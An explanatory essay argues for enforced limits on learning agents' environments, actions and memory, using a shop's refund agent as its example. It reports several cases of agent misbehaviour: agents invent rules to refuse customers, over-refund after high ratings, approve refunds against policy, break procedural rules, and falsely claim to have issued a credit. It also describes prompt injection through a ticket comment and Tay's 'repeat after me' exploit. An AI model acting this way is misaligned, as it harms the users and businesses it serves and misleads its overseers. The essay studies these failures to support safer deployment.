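# Bounding the environments in which learning agents are deployed: when to restrict a system before its behaviour has been observed in the field

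## Learning agents, their environments and what it means to bound them

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and whose behaviour comes from training or still changes with experience. Examples include driverless cars and the software that now answers customers for many shops and banks. An agent's operating environment consists of the places, users, inputs and connected systems it encounters in use. Bounding an agent means enforcing limits on that environment, on the agent's actions or on its further learning. Developers can set these limits before release, without having observed the system among real users, or wait to see how it behaves in use.

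The running example here is an online shop's customer-service agent, which can issue refunds. Such agents are already on the market. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, announced new ones on 30 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). A refund agent's mistakes seldom cost more than money, which makes them easy to reason about, but it can repeat a mistake a few thousand times before anyone checks the accounts.

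### How an agent acts and where its behaviour comes from

Most new agents of this sort run on a large language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes such an agent as working in a loop. It plans, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent plans to look up the order, queries the order database and reads the price and delivery date. In the next loop, it calls the payment tool, reads the confirmation and writes a reply.

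The model does only part of this. It produces text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, turns that text into actions and turns the results back into input for the model. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and any memory. If the harness or a tool does not carry out a request, the model's output remains text and no money moves. Reid and colleagues point out that cars and chess engines run the same kind of loop with different inputs and actions. Agents built on language models stand out because they are general-purpose.

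The planning comes from the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts until the outputs score well on examples. Developers usually test the model on examples they held back from training. A good score is evidence about average performance on more cases from the same source. It is much weaker evidence about anything else, and not only because there are too few examples.

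D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-back examples. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, such as 5 and 5 or 3 and 7, and does not determine which one to choose. Training returns just one of the possible models, and which one can depend on choices that nobody thought mattered.

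To show this, the researchers trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting point. They trained each copy 20 more times, with different seeds, to score how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models were about equally good at the task, and their scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then ran a stress test, an evaluation built to probe one specific behaviour. It measured whether each model rated sentences such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". They then correlated each model's gender associations across professions with the share of workers in each profession who are women. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, and a model's accuracy on the main task was a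 poor predictor of it.

BERT is tiny by the standards of 2026, and it scored sentences, whereas an agent would act on them. The same reasoning still applies to agents, because no set of examples covers every situation. Two refund agents with the same training could agree on every ordinary return but disagree about a parcel that the courier left with a neighbour, without anybody having decided what either should do.

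A separate problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Someone who learns to drive over a dry summer learns braking distances that are wrong on ice, and nothing about driving that summer would have exposed the error. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. A clinic using the model to help decide which lesions were suspicious would not yet have marked them.

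The two problems call for different precautions. The ink was a good predictor in the training data, so retraining on the same pictures would tend to reproduce the fault, and a developer who suspects it can test for it. With underspecification, a retrained model may have a fault its predecessor lacked, so one version passing a stress test is weak evidence about the next, even when the developer made no deliberate changes.

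### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

Some systems continue to adjust their weights after release, such as a recommendation service that its operator retrains every night on the day's clicks. Others keep the weights they shipped with. With fixed weights, a simple image classifier stays much as it was when tested, but an agent built on a language model does not.

Their weights are usually fixed in use, but their behaviour also depends on their context, which is the text given to the model at each step, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has looked up. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes from earlier conversations that the scaffold adds to the context when they seem relevant. Field learning is any change in a system's behaviour caused by its use after release, whether through new weights, memory or context. Users steered Microsoft's chatbot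 Tay into abuse within a day of its release in 2016, a notorious example of what users can do to a system in the field.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) formally represents an agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W), where M is the model, mem the memory, T the tools and W the workflow. After each task, an update rule f produces a new agent, θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it received. Freezing the weights fixes M, but the memory, tools and workflow can still change.

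One of their experiments is close to the running example. They put a service agent, built on the open model Qwen2.5-72B, through 100 rounds with simulated users and let it store its experiences and the ratings it received. Every ten rounds they ran the same sort of check, using ten test queries. The agent's behaviour was stable for most of the run and then collapsed at round 60. They traced the collapse through the logs to an unreasonable refund that the agent had granted between rounds 50 and 60. The agent had received a high rating for it and from then on treated refunds as the way to get high ratings, although its weights had not changed.

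That test used one simulated agent and a short list of queries, so it shows that a single incident can have this effect, but not how often one will. A broader test used 40 hand-written cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, with past experiences already placed in memory. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models of 2025 took the action that had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. When the researchers removed the memories, no model gave an unsafe answer. They had written the memories to be misleading, so the 60% figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in an ordinary shop, but the comparison with an empty memory isolates their effect.

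Memory can also make an agent too strict. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of drift, includes an agent that picks up the idea from web forums that customers who return a lot are cheats, and makes a rule to decline them automatically. Another agent in the tests becomes too lenient after seeing full refunds for lost parcels, and extends them to goods the customer signed for.

### Three things to limit

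An environment bound limits where the system operates. Makers of driverless cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which the car is designed to work, such as permitted roads, weather and hours. The refund agent might serve only customers who have logged in to the shop's own website and are writing in English about household goods bought in the past 90 days. Any other request triggers a safe fallback, which here means handing the conversation to a person.

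A software agent's environment includes the text it reads. In one support-desk task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the user asks only for a short status update on a ticket. The ticket contains a comment in which the customer claims that a member of staff has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. A shop could prevent the agent from acting on such a claim by having its software accept approvals only from a field that staff accounts alone can edit.

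An action bound limits what the system can do, whatever situation it is in. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the range of actions available to the agent, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. A refund agent that follows a detailed script but can pay out any sum has little autonomy and a dangerous action space. An agent that decides for itself how to handle conversations, but has read-only access to orders and a refund ceiling of $50, has more autonomy and a less dangerous action space, and is probably the safer of the two.

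A learning bound limits how the system may change. For the refund agent, the shop could keep the weights fixed, wipe the memory at the end of each conversation and refuse any new version of the model until staff have tested it. Wiping the memory would have removed the cause of the collapse at round 60. But if a whole batch of kettles has a faulty lid, the agent will then treat each complaint as if it were the first. Under a milder bound, the agent could propose notes, which an employee would have to approve before they entered memory.

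The three bounds interact. If a shop caps refunds at $20, it can be less strict about what its agent remembers, because the cap limits how much a bad habit can cost per order. Without a cap, the shop relies on the other two bounds to keep every unforeseen case away from the agent.

### An enforced limit and an instruction

Suppose the shop wants no refund to exceed the price of the goods. It can write that rule into the agent's instructions, or it can have the payment system reject any larger refund, whoever asks for it. Only the payment system's limit is a bound in the sense used here.

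*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) argues for the second route. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells the tools he describes, but his argument does not depend on them. The box is a layer of fixed rules outside the agent. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose network lets traffic out only to a gateway. The gateway holds the tools and checks every call against a written policy before letting it through. One of his sample rules permits a call to the refund tool only if it comes from the refund agent's own account and the amount is below 500.

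Rules like that let us calculate the worst case. If no refund can exceed the purchase price p of its order, and each order can have only one refund, then total refunds cannot exceed the sum of p over all orders. With a cap c on each refund, the limit falls to the sum of min(p, c). These limits hold even if the model misreads the policy or an attacker hides commands in text that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. The calculation depends on the gateway working and the tools behind it having no unexpected side effects, but not on how the model behaves.

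Instructions offer no such guarantee. Brooker argues that companies want agents because they find ways round obstacles that no programmer foresaw, and that it is hard to keep this flexibility while ruling out particular results from inside the agent. The limited measurements available are consistent with this. When Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as reference only and to decide each case independently, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. *CXBench* (2026) tested agents on 120 customer-service tasks in fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare. Of the runs that ended with the correct business record, 80% had broken a procedural rule, for instance by leaving out a required step. Digital Today also relays an IBM vice president's account of a service agent that approved refunds against its company's policy, though the report is second-hand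 and doesn't show how common the problem is.

Enforced limits also have gaps. A gateway can compare two numbers but cannot check whether the kettle was really cracked, so an undeserved refund of $30 passes as easily as a deserved one. A limit on tools also does not cover what the agent tells people. In another of the Era by Eon tasks, the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer. No connected tool can issue a credit, but the agent can still write that it has issued one. Such statements can bind the company. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information about bereavement fares that its chatbot had given a passenger. For an agent that talks to customers, sending a message is also an action, and it is much harder to bound with an exact rule than a payment is.

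### The question of timing

Companies have so far mostly kept tight limits on customer-facing agents. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in several industries, found in mid-2026 that such agents typically followed a handbook of standard procedures and declined to answer when they could find no relevant source. This made them less flexible in solving customers' problems. IMDA advises organisations to "assess and bound the risks upfront" and then widen use gradually under monitoring, reasoning that nobody can anticipate every risk.

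This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle which limits should be in place before anyone has seen a system in real use, or what would have to happen before its operator may relax them. On the day before launch, the shop has test results but no real customers. It could cap refunds at $20, start the agent with an empty memory, and make every customer with an $80 kettle wait for a person. After a month, it would know a good deal about how the agent handles small refunds but almost nothing about how it handles large ones.

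## The argument for setting bounds before release

The argument for limiting a learning agent before anyone has watched it in use comes mainly from computer ethics. Philosophers and computer scientists have made it in pieces since 2008. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. The people who release a learning agent cannot foresee everything it will do in use.
2. Some of what they fail to foresee could harm people, including people who never agreed to take part.
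3. Not knowing what an agent will do does not excuse those who release it.
4. Limits on where an agent works, what it can do or how it can change can prevent serious harm, even when nobody can predict its behaviour.
5. For some harms, limits that arrive after release arrive too late.
6. Therefore, those who release a learning agent should set such limits beforehand, and should hold back any agent for which they cannot.

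The first two premises are fairly safe. Underspecification, distribution shift and learning in the field all produce behaviour that no developer chose, and a shop's customers have rarely agreed to test its software. The next three premises are open to dispute. The conclusion is stronger than the premises support, because none of them accounts for what people lose while an agent is held back. At most, they establish a duty that a large enough benefit could override.

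### Ignorance as an excuse

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They were replying to Floridi and Sanders, who had argued that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents.

"The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents" argues that a designer's responsibility depends on how far an agent can modify the table that controls its behaviour, which looks different to a designer than to a user. If the agent cannot modify the table, the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. If the agent can modify all of it, the paper argues that the designer still has a strong moral responsibility. An agent with fixed weights and a growing memory lies between these cases. The paper extends the duty to avoid harm to people who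 buy, train or deploy an agent. It holds that none of them can plead ignorance of what the agent would eventually do, because that ignorance "is itself an ethical lapse".

*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* argues that people who release agents no human can fairly answer for have chosen to trust a learning algorithm and to do without any practice for assigning responsibility. This responds to the objection that nobody can fairly be blamed for a learning machine's later behaviour, because blame requires control and nobody controls what the machine will become. An article on AIhub similarly complains that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from human choices about training, permissions and deployment. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, disputes the common view that an artificial agent cannot be responsible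 because somebody designed it. But even if the agent deserved some of the blame, that would do little to excuse the designer, because two parties can share the blame for the same mistake, such as a bad refund.

The premise that ignorance is no excuse holds only in a weaker form. A driver who sets off without checking the brakes is at fault, even if he could not have known which corner they would fail on, because checking them was easy. But every new product has effects its makers did not foresee, so nobody could sell one if ignorance were never an excuse. The developer of a learning agent has less excuse because they know it will probably surprise them and they have practical ways to limit the damage. How much their ignorance excuses them depends on how good those methods are.

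### Tay

On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the manner of a teenage girl, on Twitter. It was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24, and Microsoft wanted it to pick up habits of speech from the people who talked to it. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company said it had planned a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions. Tay was soon posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours. By Friday its head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016).

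Some of Tay's offensive tweets had a simpler cause than the learning that people usually blame. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, pointed to a badly conceived feature that let anyone who told Tay to "repeat after me" make it post whatever they typed next. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported that many of the most glaring tweets were produced this way. Microsoft could have removed the feature without knowing anything about how Tay learned. Other remarks came unprompted. Zeus News reported one from an otherwise dull conversation, in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". It is unclear whether Tay picked up that association from users or from its original training data.

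The better evidence for bounding environments comes from XiaoIce, a well-behaved chatbot similar to Tay that Microsoft released in China in 2014. Some 40 million people were using it, and its success led the company to wonder how such a bot would do in what it called a "radically different cultural environment". Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* notes that some of the coverage after Tay's failure called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two. The comparison is not a clean experiment, since the bots differed in language as well as in users. Still, Microsoft had learned little about Tay's users from two years of good experience with XiaoIce's.

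Lee had attributed Tay's behaviour to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability Microsoft had missed. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017) judge the company more harshly, arguing that software which learns from the public always has some vulnerability of this sort. In their view, Microsoft may not have been able to predict this attack, but it should have expected Tay to behave in some unforeseen way, and reduced that risk before release.

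They then set out four duties for developers of such software. One is to control the environment in which it first learns. Microsoft could have regulated the conversations that reached Tay, recruited volunteers, varied the conditions and recorded how the bot changed. Another duty is political, because the public needs better law and something like the boards that review university research on human subjects. Their example is a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The Tesla's driver had opted in to trying the system, but the lorry's driver had not. Developers should also be unusually open about what they do not know, since a review board cannot do its work if it sees only the reassuring evidence. Finally, developers owe the public more testing, filtering and safety features, and more time before the software affects anyone outside the development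 process.

This list contains a tension. Wolf and colleagues hold that nobody can be confident how learning software will behave, because of its nature. If so, extra testing provides less assurance than it does for ordinary software, and most of the assurance has to come from the controlled environment.

They also think that human monitoring would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in under a day. If a moderator took ten seconds over each, approving them all would have taken about 270 hours, or eleven moderators on duty at all times. Microsoft could have afforded that. Limiting Tay to a thousand invited users would have required far fewer moderators, but those users would probably not have attacked the bot, just as the groups in Microsoft's own studies evidently had not. The restriction would therefore have limited the harm but might not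 have exposed the weakness.

*Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust* (2011), by the same three authors, had gone further. It preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable" and said that the use of self-modifying code and neural networks should be restricted for the public's safety. Developers have ignored the advice about neural networks, which now run nearly every new agent. The advice about self-modification survives in milder forms, such as wiping the memory of an agent that handles refunds after each conversation.

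### Envelopes as a condition of acceptability

In robotics, a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space it can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, extended the term to surroundings that people adapt so that a machine of limited ability can do its job. His standard example is the dishwasher, which cannot recognise dishes and would be useless in an open kitchen, but works inside a closed box with racks that hold the dishes where the water will hit them. Writing in the Financial Times, he made the same point about industrial robots, noting that manufacturers build artificial environments around the robots that make cars instead of having them work in ordinary surroundings.

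*AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) turned Floridi's explanation of why such machines succeed into a moral test, under which a machine is acceptable only inside a suitable envelope. Robbins was responding to demands that opaque algorithms explain their decisions. He accepts this demand for loan decisions, because a refused applicant deserves a reason. But a program that recognises cancerous moles better than dermatologists may do so because it doesn't use reasons that a person could put into words, and requiring such reasons could make the program worse. Robbins would let the program stay opaque as long as people know enough about everything around it.

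To show what goes wrong without an envelope, he imagines a humanoid robot washing the dishes. It meets situations that nobody planned for, so it may scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or wash a tablet computer. Its task is also vague, since "wash the dishes" may or may not include finding them around the house, putting them away and sweeping up broken glass. Its owner may also expect things it cannot do.

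Building an envelope requires knowing a machine's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. Boundaries are the situations the machine can be expected to meet, and inputs are what its sensors or code take in from those situations. A robot vacuum cleaner's boundary is one floor of a home, which its owner can inspect for hazards. A robot that guides blind people outdoors has no such boundary, so nobody can list its inputs. The table compares Robbins's mole program with the refund agent.

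| What to know | Mole program | Refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Pictures of moles | Vast amounts of text that the shop has never seen |
| Inputs | A picture of a mole | Order records, and anything a customer types |
| Function | To classify moles | To settle returns |
| Outputs | Malignant or not malignant | Payments, database queries and free text |
| Boundaries | Patients like those in the training pictures | Logged-in customers with recent purchases of household goods |

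Robbins says a machine may face situations that nobody can list, as long as its possible outputs are such that this does not matter. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only produce legal moves. Even if someone fed it security-camera footage from all over the world, the worst result would be a strange move in Go.

Let I be the set of situations a machine may meet and O the set of outputs it can produce. A developer who can list I needs to check only the outputs that could occur in those situations. A developer who cannot list I has to choose O so that the harm from any output in it is acceptable in every situation. An environment bound, which shrinks I, or an action bound, which shrinks O, can therefore make the machine safer. Neither method requires predicting what the machine will choose, which is the main reason to think that limits can prevent harm nobody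 has predicted.

Few outputs are harmless in themselves, so a developer has to consider what people and other machines will do with them. Robbins discusses a program that listens to emergency calls and reports whether the caller's voice patterns suggest a cardiac arrest. A false alarm wastes an ambulance trip. If the program misses a real arrest, he says, the consequences are the same as if it had not been there. This is true only if call handlers don't treat the lack of an alert as evidence against an arrest. Once they rely on the program, a "no" may lead them to ask fewer questions, leaving the patient worse off than without it.

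Robbins poses a dilemma for anyone who would release a machine without an envelope. Either we know too little about the machine to build one, and so cannot prevent the harm, or we know that the machine will do harm where we mean to put it, but the envelope is too expensive or impractical. He puts digital assistants in the first group. In May 2018 a woman reported that her Amazon Echo had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees. Amazon explained that the device had misheard a series of commands, which gave other owners little idea how to avoid the same thing. Robbins puts driverless cars in the second group, because they would need roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. He thinks regulators should accept neither situation.

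The argument about driverless cars neglects the comparison with human drivers, who do a great deal of harm. A machine that does some harm may still do less than they do. Robbins recognises this issue in another example, a robot that decides which hospital patients to treat first. He grants that the robot might do less harm than human staff, but thinks it is nearly impossible to establish this before using it. That is plausible if the only options are to test it in a laboratory or use it in every hospital in the country. But a trial in one hospital, with a nurse checking each decision, would produce some of the missing evidence, and regulators have since let driverless cars onto roads under permits that allow wider use in stages.

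### Release as an experiment

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) offers a way to justify such trials. It starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know its effects on society. By the time they know the effects, the technology is too entrenched to change. Van de Poel argues that better forecasting helps only to a point and can draw attention to thrilling but very unlikely scenarios, such as "grey goo", a swarm of self-replicating nanorobots that consumes the planet.

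Van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and asks what would make the experiment acceptable. Informed consent is the usual answer in medicine, but it fits badly here. Developers may be unable to identify everyone their technology affects, and requiring individual consent would give each person a veto. Sometimes the information people would need to consent does not exist yet. Van de Poel adapted the requirements of three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, into sixteen conditions. One replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. Others give the people affected a say in how the experiment runs and a right to withdraw from it.

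Several conditions concern harm. Developers should first learn what they can by other reasonable means, such as laboratory and field tests. They should monitor the experiment and be able and willing to stop it. They should contain the risks as far as reasonably possible and scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. They should avoid irreversible harm where possible and compensate people for any they cannot avoid.

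Containment and gradual scaling are separate controls. Suppose a shop lets 500 customers use its refund agent, with one refund each and a cap of $20. It can lose at most $10,000. If it then admits 5,000 customers and raises the cap to $80, it can lose up to $400,000, forty times as much. The shop will also struggle to tell whether any new trouble comes from the customers or from the larger refunds. Changing one limit at a time adds a few weeks, but it keeps each increase in possible loss smaller and makes the source of any trouble easier to identify.

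Limits added after release come too late for some harms but not for others. If the agent overpays for a kettle, the shop can correct its accounts and lower the cap the next morning. But Microsoft could not make people forget what they had read after taking Tay down, and nobody can take back a private conversation once someone else has received it. The case for acting before release is therefore strongest where harm is irreversible or spreads faster than the people watching can react. For small, reversible harms, a developer can reasonably start with looser limits and tighten them if necessary.

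Robbins wants the relevant knowledge before release and calls it unethical to use a program outside testing when nobody knows how well it works. Van de Poel thinks society will get some of that knowledge only by using the technology. His view seems better for learning agents, because nobody can satisfy a rule that requires knowing how a system behaves in the field but forbids deploying it there. He does not require developers to understand everything first, but he still wants containment, monitoring and a means of stopping in place when deployment begins.

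His conditions are also weaker than rules. He calls them prima facie obligations, which bind unless stronger moral reasons override them, and says they are not a checklist. This makes them hard to enforce, since a developer in a hurry can always claim that such a reason exists. The word "experiment" is also open to doubt. *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to a collection on experiments and new technologies, relates an argument by Kroes that "control" loses its usual scientific meaning when the thing under study includes both people and machines. A chemist can hold the temperature fixed, but a shop cannot stop its customers from telling each other which complaints get a refund.

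### Innovation, components and a world that suits machines

Limits may also deprive people of useful technology. Robbins considers Elon Musk's remark that critics of driverless cars are "killing people" because the cars would save lives in the long run. He admits that his requirement would take away Tesla's Autopilot. He replies that successful AI systems already have envelopes, and gives AlphaGo, spam filters, fraud detection and programs that read X-rays as examples.

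This was a fair description of the field in 2019, but it is much less so in 2026, when general-purpose agents are widely sold. It also didn't address Musk's point, because spam filters don't help the people whom safer cars would have saved. Addressing that point requires estimating the losses from delay and what can be learned during it, which economists have tried to model.

Bounds sometimes let an organisation adopt a system it would otherwise have to refuse. In *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) studied an organisation that used such bounds, which they call envelopment, to manage the trade-off between its models' performance and their explainability. The study shows that envelopment can make it possible to use an opaque model, though a single exploratory case cannot establish how often this works.

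Another difficulty is deciding what to put the envelope around. A driverless car contains many programs, and one that only counts the people in the cabin from a camera image would easily pass Robbins's test while the car as a whole failed. Robbins replies that the whole car should be evaluated, because passengers and pedestrians experience its turns and braking, not the output of a single sensor. He adds that each program inside should also have its own envelope, with the carmaker as the user. This requirement is modest for the cabin camera but becomes a serious obstacle when a component is a large language model.

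Critics also worry about how envelopes affect everyone else. Floridi himself raised the concern that the easiest way to make a simple machine work may be to rearrange the world around it, so that people then have to adjust. In *Enveloping the World* (2013) he asked whether technologies will enable us or "constrain our physical and conceptual spaces". Robbins imagines roads rebuilt for driverless cars while people who cannot afford one make do with crumbling infrastructure. The foreword to *Reengineering Humanity* (2018) describes a further danger, that people come to see themselves as things to engineer and optimise.

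Robbins concedes that an envelope can be unethical. His remedy is to work out what envelope a machine would need before releasing it, so that people can decide whether the machine is worth it. That is a good reason to do the work early, since nobody can refuse a road system once it is built. But the remedy leaves open who decides. The shop's managers may think it a small matter to serve only customers who log in and write in English, and some of the customers will disagree. Van de Poel's conditions are more helpful because they include a fair distribution of hazards and benefits and extra protection for vulnerable people. The shop could, at some cost, keep a telephone line open for anyone its bounds exclude.

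The objection is also stronger against some bounds than others. Clearing cyclists off a road deprives them of its use, while a refund cap in the payment system mostly takes up some of the shop's staff time and makes a few customers wait. Software agents can often have strict action bounds without any change to the world around them.

### General-purpose systems

Robbins accepted that his requirements would exclude general AI, meaning a machine with many tasks, a variety of outputs and unlimited inputs. He set the problem aside because such machines were "not even on the horizon", and compared discussing their ethics to debating whether to eat unicorn meat. Ordinary products now fit his description of general AI. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes agents that companies market as able to plan, generate code that writes more code, and carry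 out multi-step actions across different apps. Robbins excluded general machines for their breadth, so his reason applies to these agents whether or not they are as intelligent as people.

Taken literally, his argument rules out most language-model agents, because their inputs are unlimited and many of their outputs can do harm. A defender could accept this and say that companies should never have released them. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help a shop choose between a refund agent with a $20 cap and one with full access to the bank account, because both use the same general model and fail in the same way.

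The alternative is to apply the test to each deployment instead of each model. Aalto University's *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety* recommends something close to this, shifting attention from the model to the people, processes, data flows and technical architecture around it. In a precedent from his own paper, Robbins imagines a machine with spinning blades and swinging hammers whose inputs, training data and way of deciding are all unknown. He says it would still be acceptable in the protected arena of the television programme *Robot Wars*, where the strength of the arena makes up for what is unknown about the machine.

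The argument also has some theoretical support. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) proposes that no AI system can have both the greatest possible scope (the ability to handle the open-ended real world) and the greatest possible certainty (provable correctness). If that is right, nobody should expect a proof that a general model behaves well everywhere, but a developer can gain certainty in a particular use by giving up scope there. That certainty covers only what the developer has narrowed, such as the losses under a refund cap. The model itself remains as broad and unpredictable as before.

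This move requires dropping Robbins's demand that each component have its own envelope. The shop does not know what text its model learned from, and the model has no single function. The shop can only limit the channels through which the model's outputs take effect. This works well for payments. If every possible refund is small enough to tolerate, the rule about harmless outputs is satisfied whatever customers type. It works less well for messages, which can bind the shop as Air Canada's chatbot bound the airline. The shop could restrict the agent to approved templates, but it would then lose much of what it bought a language model for.

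Bounding each deployment separately also does not account for harms that add up across deployments. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same model and each has set a sensible cap on its losses of $2,000 a day. If an update introduces a fault, or someone publishes a trick that works on all of them, the shops together could lose $20 million in a day. No single shop can see this risk or do much about it. The model's developer can reduce it by sending the update to a few shops first, which applies van de Poel's gradual scaling to the model. So the developer keeps some of the responsibility, as Grodzinsky and colleagues argued in 2008, even when every customer has set its own limits.

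The approach is weakest for products that people buy because they can do many things. A personal assistant that reads its owner's mail, browses the web and pays for things is designed to handle unlimited inputs, and if its maker removed every output that could do harm, it would do little of what people buy it for. The maker can instead require the owner's approval for payments and for messages to strangers. Those outputs then become proposals, which are harmless only if the owner reads them before agreeing.

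## How much testing can show before release

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 10,000 cases before launch and finds no mistakes. The agent may still make mistakes, but they are probably rare, and a short calculation puts an upper limit on how common they could be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent fails in any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the luckier a clean run would be. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

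(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials with no failure. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such n-trial tests would include at least one failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Doctors use the rule for harms that have not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was addressed to surgeons who claimed no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above 5%, but not a rate of 4%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that the conclusion also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If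 the shop's checkers would notice only half of all undeserved refunds, the upper limit on the rate of such refunds doubles to 6/n.

### Proving a car safe by driving it

The rule requires a great deal of testing when failures are rare and serious. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If nobody dies during testing, the distance is 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. The times in the table are for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

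| Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed to show a rate no worse | Miles needed to show a rate 20% better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million (12.5 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million (2 months) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million (1 month) | 65 million (3 years) |

Requiring autonomous cars to drive 275 million miles without a death is a strict test. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so cars exactly as safe as human drivers would fail 95% of the time. Cars twice as safe would still fail nearly 80% of the time. If one person dies during the test, the cars need to drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same safety claim.

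The human rate is also uncertain. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it includes drunk drivers. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites researcher Philip Koopman's estimate that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. Showing that a self-driving system is as safe as they are would take about 600 million miles without a death.

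Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish the safety of self-driving cars before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Waymo has since built up a long crash record for its driverless taxis, but it did so by carrying passengers on public roads.

### What the refund agent could cost

The shop's position is much easier. After 10,000 test cases without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million cases. If the payment system caps each refund at $50 and allows one per case, 300 bad refunds cost at most $15,000. Without the cap, the agent might refund a $2,000 fridge each time, and 300 failures could cost $600,000.

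In general, the expected loss over N cases is at most N × p × c, where p is the failure rate and c is the cap. More testing can lower only the shop's estimate of p. To cut this limit from $15,000 to $1,500, the shop could run 100,000 clean cases instead of 10,000, or lower the cap to $5. Lowering the cap is more certain, because the payment system enforces it whatever the true failure rate is.

If the tests turned out to be worthless and the agent got every case wrong, a million cases could cost $50 million. A second limit, on total refunds per day, would cap the daily loss. The shop can know before it tests anything that, with a limit of $2,000 a day, the payment system would stop after 40 refunds of $50, even if all of them were wrong.

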